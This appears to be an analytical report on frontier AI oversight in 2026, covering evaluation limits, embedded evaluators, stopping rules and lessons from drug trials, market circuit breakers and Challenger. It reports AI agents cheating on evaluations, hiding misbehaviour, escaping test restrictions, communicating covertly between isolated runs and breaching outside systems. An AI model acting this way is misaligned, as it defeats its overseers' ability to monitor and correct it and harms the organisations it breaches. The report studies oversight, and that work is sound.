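It is better to examine the company on a regular schedule and leave only the model for the last two weeks before the deadline. METR tried this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies provided their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. A company's monitoring and security change more slowly than its models, so much of this evidence should still be valid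 when a release date approaches. Evaluators would have to update it after any major incident, and it would not cover a dangerous ability that first appears in the new model.

### Where the measurements give out

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

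The problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that it had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. A strong model's result therefore depends heavily on which long tasks are in the set, and it is often off by a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting a different but reasonable curve can lower the estimate by up to 35%.

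Cheating made matters worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
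| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Outside evaluation is meant to avoid this reliance on the developer's own numbers.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In November, METR updated its tasks, adding longer ones and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving where a computer could check the answer but did worse where the task required judgement. When METR asked models to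 design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. That is somewhat reassuring about automated research, but people have to score tasks that require judgement, so the improved test presumably takes longer to run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from records of real work that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was far longer than four hours, but the two results are compatible because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real research depends on a lot of background knowledge. OpenAI's figures also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

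Decision-makers can still use uncertain figures by working out what they would decide at each end of the range. If a model with an 11-hour horizon and one with a 270-hour horizon would need the same safeguards, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If they would need different ones, the developer has not yet shown that the weaker safeguards are enough.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody was testing for, but only after someone recognises the incident. OpenAI took from May to July to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in the meantime, agents in training and in cybersecurity tests got past restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. After OpenAI removed their means of communicating,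 the agents built a replacement within days of the tests restarting.

On 26 June, in the middle of that period, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It took some comfort from the incidents OpenAI had caught, reasoning that a company able to catch such obvious faults would probably also catch worse ones, and it praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. The reasoning was sensible, and METR warned that a model showing much less misbehaviour might have learned to hide it. But OpenAI had not yet understood the most serious incident when METR published.

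After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of past test runs and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. At that rate, about one in 35,000, a random sample of 1,000 records would have had only about a 3% chance of including even one incident. Anthropic also knew what to look for, because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar failure. Prompt disclosure therefore lets other developers check their own records sooner than if they waited for the same problem to become obvious.

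OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two of its outside testing partners had also found model activity beyond the intended limits of their tests. In some cybersecurity tests, testers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so a more revealing test can also be more dangerous. After last summer, no developer can ignore that danger when weighing the downsides of testing.

Monitoring after release runs continuously and covers uses that no tester thought of, but on the day of a decision it covers only earlier models. Even a large sample leaves some doubt. If Anthropic had found no incidents in its 141,000 records, and the records would have shown every incident, it could have been 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 47,000. At that rate, a model that ran a million similar tasks a day could still cause about 21 incidents a day. Developers have no such records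 for models whose weights are published.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who arrive two weeks before release have little chance of spotting a two-month-old warning in a developer's records. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment on 12 September.

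The two companies have since given quite different kinds of access. Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI had already run a pilot with METR and the research group Redwood in the summer, as CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms.

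| Evaluator and company | Access | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Not stated | Its own assessments; Anthropic may ask for removals in narrow categories, which METR may discuss |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | One researcher each, escorted, with internal code, documents and some staff | 21 July to 11 August | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and they could not disclose the redactions |
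| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people studying whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests and their results | Six weeks | Nothing on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
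| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not stated | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Thezvi welcomes the OpenAI projects but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of the idea. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise.

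OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of work. The worry about secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen one company's methods might later work for a rival, but it doesn't justify every restriction. The limit on conversations with staff looks especially harmful after a summer in which engineers saw a warning sign and didn't know what it meant. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

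Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the promise, but some of its evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has objected to such ties in an open letter.

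### What clinical trials do about repeated looks

Medicine has long had outsiders review evidence as it comes in. In a large drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or a comparison group, and results build up over months or years. If the drug is plainly saving or killing people, it would be wrong to wait for the planned end. But the company or the treating doctors might change how they ran the trial if they saw the early results. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring board, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who see the results for each group while the sponsor does not. The board recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

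Checking results repeatedly during a trial makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers summarise the difference between the groups as *z*, the observed difference divided by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. They usually call a result significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the drug does nothing, a single look will pass that limit 5% of the time. If a board takes five evenly spaced looks and stops whenever the result passes the limit, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. The rate would be about 23% if the looks were independent, but each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

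Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution in 1979. Their limits are very strict at first and relax as the data build up. With five looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Look | Share of planned data | Limit for *z* | Chance of passing it at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
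| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A board using these limits stops the trial at the first look only if the difference is very large. By the last look the limit is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the trial loses little by having looked early. In 1981 the board of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, an American study of the drug propranolol, used such limits when it recommended stopping about nine months early because fewer patients on the drug were dying.

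Fixing the limits beforehand carries over well to AI, where the temptation is often to keep testing rather than to stop early. A developer that wants to release a model may keep adjusting and retesting it until it passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one round of tests. If the developer runs up to five independent rounds and accepts the first pass, the chance of clearing the model rises to 41%. To prevent this, the developer can decide in writing before testing how many rounds to run and what result would stop the release. It should not copy the O'Brien-Fleming limits, though, because they make early stopping difficult in order to avoid false alarms. Where missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm, an early warning should need less proof. Trial boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

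Another practice worth copying is a board that sees data the sponsor does not. In AI evaluation, the developer usually sees everything and decides what the evaluator may see. METR's task set is a partial exception, because about 85% of it is private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on those tasks. An outside body could go further by keeping both the tests and the interim results to itself until the agreed date.

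The statistical methods used in drug trials apply less well to AI models. A trial has a control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. Testers can compare a new model with the previous one, but a difference may come from the tools or instructions they used. The drug also stays the same throughout a trial, whereas developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so results from different versions can't simply be combined. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about how its evaluation worked. Release to a limited group comes closest to a proper trial. If the developer left the model unchanged and gave it to a random half of the eligible users, the other half would be a control group, and a board could track the cumulative difference in incidents against limits it had set beforehand.

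## Stopping rules written in advance

A stopping rule is a decision, made in advance, that certain evidence will halt work. The limits a trial board sets before it sees any data are one example. AI developers write their stopping rules into safety frameworks, and they do so early because people judge evidence badly when a release is close. By then the company has spent heavily on the model, its staff have worked on it for months, and a rival may be about to launch. A manager who agreed in January that a certain test result should stop a release can easily find reasons in September to treat that result as an exception.

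A rule written in advance also saves time, because staff only have to establish whether the model meets the condition and don't have to argue about what to do if it does. But the people who write the rule know less about the model than those who later apply it.

A complete stopping rule has a measured trigger, a stated response, a person or body that declares the trigger met, and a condition for restarting. US stock exchanges have a simple one. If the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. The index is public, the exchanges apply the rule without discussion, and trading restarts when the 15 minutes are up.

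Amodei's November essay contains a stopping rule that lacks most of these parts. He believes people can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That action is clear, but he names no result that would change the company's mind. Thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

### Three frameworks compared

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes these rules as "if-then commitments", which require a developer to have certain safeguards if its model has a certain ability. He compares the early ones to a minimum viable product, an unpolished first version that a company tries out and improves. He argues that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, so critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their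 frameworks and resolve the questions they have left open.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

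| Part of the rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; ability to carry out serious sabotage; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and evading human control |
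| Response | Planned safeguards and published risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High; safeguards during development too at Critical | A safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use at the AI research levels |
| Who declares it met | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
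| Condition for restarting | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of Anthropic's lead | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case that those bodies find adequate |

Most of the triggers are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a model fits them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a measurement. It is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain, so a ninefold gain would become 81-fold.

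Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording affects the dispute over whether METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it. The threshold requires only that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling, so a calculation that counts only AI's share of the speed-up is stricter than Anthropic's own test. METR's best guess comes close to meeting that test, although METR compared the pace with 2025, whereas Anthropic's baseline is its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI.

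Under Google DeepMind's framework, testers allow for imprecise measurement by setting an alert below the critical level. The alert should go off before a model reaches that level, which gives the company time to prepare but also causes more false alarms.

The conditions for restarting differ more than the triggers for stopping. In August, OpenAI paused training runs until they met new security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Under Anthropic's policy, a delay can also end because a competitor has caught up, even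 if the model has become no safer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had a firmer rule until it replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Under the original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would have to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

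The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. The company also found that it could not say far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It called fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

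The new policy still includes two promises to delay models that cross the automated research threshold, and no others. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until it can make one as strong. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

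Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking its word. But he argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments later. In a second post with the same title, he describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and judges for itself what counts as a strong argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favorable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

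Other developers had already said that their commitments could depend on what rivals did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Since October 2024, Anthropic's own policy had allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk from AI systems, including its own.

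The company's later conduct supports both sides. It kept Mythos from general release until June and in November delayed a training run by at least six weeks, so it still holds models back. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but any company has that freedom without a policy. Under the old rule, an employee or a journalist could have pointed to a sentence that the company was breaking, unless Anthropic had openly invoked its exception. Without that rule, if Anthropic had released Mythos in February, they would have had only their own opinion against the company's.

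Anthropic now publishes goals that outsiders can check. In February it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of the programme's results. A public deadline like this can get safety work done, but if Anthropic had missed it, the policy would have required the company to explain the failure and would not have held back any model.

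### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI faced a test of its own rule on 7 August, when it announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in well-secured systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI was still evaluating the model. The company had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

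If a model was found to be Critical, the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to have safeguards during development as well as before release, and to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Strictly, these requirements did not apply in August, because nobody had yet declared Astra Critical. OpenAI nevertheless stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights, and allowed the rest to continue. On 18 August, many of its Astra and cybersecurity research projects were still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

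OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, limiting its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The trigger had worked well, because acting on a suspicion gave OpenAI 25 days to tighten security before it had a firm answer. It is much harder to tell whether the company met the condition for restarting. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so it was apparently still deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one. It then judged that Astra met the requirements. OpenAI had said that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment, but the framework left the decision to OpenAI.

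Companies have a motive to revise a rule just before it applies to them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic gave a sensible reason, that weapons makers were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revised a rule for good reasons or for convenience. A developer could avoid this suspicion by relaxing rules only for models whose training has not yet begun, while letting stricter rules take effect at once.

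### Waiting periods

A threshold on dangerous abilities works only if testers can recognise the danger. A waiting period avoids this weakness because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found a problem. Anthropic's rule bars a new model from capability research for 14 days after training. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even this short delay prevents a model from starting on its successor immediately, and he may lengthen the delay. He presents it as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

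If a company must wait before using each new model to build the next, the time between models can never fall below the length of the wait, which limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company needs 80 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it, so that later models take 40 days, then 20, then 10. Without a wait, seven models would take about 159 days, and the total would never exceed 160 days however many models the company built. With a 14-day wait after each model, seven would take about 257 days. With a 75-day wait, the middle of the range that Amodei proposes for the law, they would take about 684 days.

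The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes the company does nothing while it waits. In practice, its staff would keep working with older models, at whatever speed those models allowed. The rule therefore ensures that any speed-up comes from models people have had some time to study, but it doesn't cap the pace of research.

Fourteen days is just enough for an evaluation like METR's of Opus 5.5, which took 10 business days. METR's fuller study of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), which would fit within a 90-day wait. But evaluators would need access from the first day, and the company would have to act on what they found. Anthropic's present rule ends the wait after 14 days regardless of what the evaluators have learned. Amodei's proposed law is stronger on this point because a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA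 de frontera*.

Diario TI adds that the proposed wait would apply only to much more capable models and that safety work would be exempt. Both limits make sense, but they would be hard to enforce. A company could avoid the wait by training a series of modestly better models. Safety and capability research also overlap. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Someone would have to decide which projects counted as safety work, and a developer in a hurry would have an incentive to define it broadly.

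### Gates that no benefit can outweigh

Under most of the rules so far, a company can decide that a model's benefits justify its remaining risks, and Anthropic's risk reports must explain that judgement. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) want to rule out this trade-off for the most serious dangers. They propose gates that are either open or closed, so that a breach automatically stops deployment and no other score can offset it.

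Suppose a developer scores a model out of 1 on four measures and requires an average of 0.7. The model gets 0.9 for usefulness, 0.9 for reliability, 0.9 for security and 0.2 for its safeguards against weapons use. Its average is 0.725, so it passes even though those safeguards are weak. If the developer set a gate requiring at least 0.7 for safeguards, the model would fail no matter how useful it was. Older industries set some safety goals this way. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

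Amin and colleagues base their case on how people behave under pressure. Engineers in a race focus on what they can measure, such as speed and test scores, and discount harms spread across many people. They may sincerely support a voluntary guideline and still bypass it as a deadline approaches, while tired reviewers start approving whatever they see. A gate that nobody can override removes that temptation. The evidence comes from a review of 130 studies that extends well beyond frontier AI, so it supports the general point about people more strongly than any particular gate. A gate would also suit the extinction risks for which the rule for waiting fails.

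The main objection to a gate is that a small error in measurement or in the wording of the rule can flip the result. If a company had set a gate at a 100-hour time horizon, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced opposite results depending on whether runs in which the model cheated counted as failures or successes. Under its early policy, Anthropic once completed its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its teams were improving the tests. A strict gate would have penalised the company for better work. Anthropic also decided that one of the policy's original thresholds, for models that can copy themselves and survive independently, was too low to justify the stronger safeguards attached to it.

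A strict gate may also discourage people from testing for problems. If one bad result can stop a release with no appeal, a manager has a reason to choose an easier test or postpone the harder one. Replacing the gate with a "strong argument" removes that incentive but returns the decision to people who want to release the model.

The objection is a good reason to limit the number of gates, but not to abandon them. Gates suit dangers so severe that no plausible benefit would change the decision, and a developer can set them with a margin for error. It can also treat unresolved doubt as a failure, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Someone outside the company could be allowed to correct an obvious mistake in the rule, as long as the commercial cost of stopping does not count as a mistake.

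### Circuit breakers in stock markets

Stock markets have used automatic stopping rules, usually called circuit breakers, for decades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6% in one day. A presidential task force recommended trading halts to give people time to assess the news and arrange credit, and US exchanges introduced them in 1988.

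The exchanges originally set the triggers in index points. As share prices rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges had raised the triggers by 27 October 1997, but the rule still closed the market early that day after a drop of only about 7%. They switched to percentages the following year. A threshold for AI can go out of date in the same way, for example if it relies on a set of test tasks that every new model can complete.

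Since 2013 the US rule for halting stock trading has had three steps, based on daily falls in the S&P 500. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The fall never reached 13%. The halts did not prevent losses, and on some days the index fell further after trading resumed, closing about 12% down on the 16th. But trading resumed in an orderly way each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed these events found no sign that investors had rushed to sell as the fall approached 7%.

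China's version failed within four trading days. From the start of 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

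The 5% trigger was too close to normal trading. Chinese shares had fallen that far in a day several times the previous summer, whereas no US halt occurred between 1997 and March 2020. The two limits were also too close together. After a 5% fall, investors knew that a further two-point drop would prevent them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might want to sell had a reason to do so at once. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the United States, after a 7% fall, the market had to drop another six points to trigger the next halt, which would last only 15 minutes.

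AI developers could face a magnet effect too. If a law required a long wait after training, a company might use a half-trained model for research, since the waiting period would not yet have begun. If developers expected a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level, some might publish sooner. A government can reduce the rush by applying a new rule to models already in training and by measuring their ability at regular points during training. It can also tighten restrictions in several moderate steps, so that reaching the first does not signal that a complete ban is close.

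The measurements that trigger an AI hold are mostly private, unlike stock prices. A developer can see its model approaching a threshold and hurry or change its plans, while outsiders learn of it only if the developer tells them. Regularly reporting test results to an outside body would reduce that advantage.

The restart condition also has to be different. A fifteen-minute halt can help a market because investors may need only time to take in the news, although in China on 7 January they returned with the same fears and the same rule was still in force. A dangerous model is no safer after two weeks unless someone has used the time to find and repair the fault. Amodei's waiting periods can allow time for checking, but a hold that follows a known danger should end when the developer has shown that the repair works. Circuit breakers also stop every trader at once, so nobody loses customers by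 obeying them, whereas a developer that follows its own stopping rule may lose customers to competitors that carry on.

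## Who can say no inside a company

At the leading developers, the person who applies a stopping rule works for the company that loses sales by stopping. Usually, a team evaluates the model, an advisory group or a responsible officer reviews the results, the chief executive decides whether to release it, and the board oversees the decision. People can object at every stage, but few can stop the release.

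### How a release decision travels

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff test a model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends what level and type of safeguards the model needs. Its members work for the chief executive, who can approve or reject the recommendation or designate someone else to decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws, but it kept the older framework as the foundation for its internal practice (OpenAI, 2026).

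The board committee has the strongest formal power to stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even for a model that met the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI but not on the company's board. Soon afterwards he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, citing confidentiality. The agreement was about releases, but OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened in training and testing.

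Since August, staff much further down have had some power over training. When OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They apparently don't have to ask the chief executive first. But this is an expectation rather than a requirement, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who prevails if the security team wants to pause and the research team doesn't.

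At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, the officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions, so the officer could in principle block them. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He knows the models well and would be hard to ignore, but as a founder he also has an interest in their success.

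Anthropic designed its board to be less commercial than most. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the founders were handing control of the board to a group of experts who would gain only a limited amount from the company's success. This group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects directors, who can replace the chief executive. These powers could change the company's direction over a year or two, but they are a slow way to stop a release planned for next week.

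In practice, Amodei has made these decisions himself since the company was small. In the summer of 2022, he decided not to release the first Claude and to keep testing it internally, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

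Google DeepMind and Meta describe their decision-makers more vaguely. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lists several internal councils that may review and approve the response when a model triggers an alert. Meta's framework, from the same month, lets a leadership team request more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Neither framework names a person who makes the final decision or gives the staff who evaluate a model the power to block it.

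### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA had a formal process for approving launches, and engineers had advised against this one the evening before.

The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Rubber rings sealed the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers expected them to be at about 29°F (−2°C) in the morning. On a conference call, Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F.

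NASA managers on the call attacked the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. The most senior of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then voted to launch, without asking the engineers to vote.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that his side had tried and failed to prove that the booster would not work. In earlier reviews, contractors had to show that they were ready to fly. This time the managers treated the launch as safe unless the engineers could prove it was dangerous. When evidence is ambiguous, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose testers put the chance of a serious fault in an AI model at somewhere between 1% and 20%. A manager who wants proof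 of danger will release the model, and one who wants proof of safety will hold it, though both accept the testers' estimate.

The engineers' case was stronger than it seemed that night. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The link to temperature showed up when the commission also counted the flights without damage, which required no new tests. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage was about one in 300.

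Rosenbacke and colleagues use the rocket launch as a model of good control, because each station answers in turn before lift-off and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. NASA had such a procedure in 1986, but it failed to stop the Challenger launch. The people who objected had no place in the procedure and their managers did not pass the objection on, so the officials with final authority over the launch never heard about it. An AI company could make the same mistake if its evaluation team sends its doubts to an advisory group, the group sends a shorter version to the chief executive, and the board sees only the recommendation.

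The engineers' warning before the Challenger launch looks more decisive in hindsight than warnings usually are, because people forget the objections that came before safe launches. Challenger therefore does not show that every objector should have a veto. NASA could also have waited for warmer weather with very little loss, whereas holding back an AI model can mean a delay of weeks. But the people who decided to launch should at least have heard the objection and had to answer it.

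Anthropic handled a similar warning better in February 2025. Shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch for more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay painful. He had made the company resolve the doubt before launch instead of requiring his staff to prove the danger, but another chief executive under the same pressure could have chosen otherwise.

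### A test for claims of control

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test with four requirements that outsiders can apply to any company that claims someone inside it can say no.

- **A named owner.** This is a person with defined authority who can later explain the decision. A committee or job title does not count.
- **A date.** The company must state when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
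- **A number.** Someone else must be able to measure it, for example by counting how many decisions changed after a challenge.
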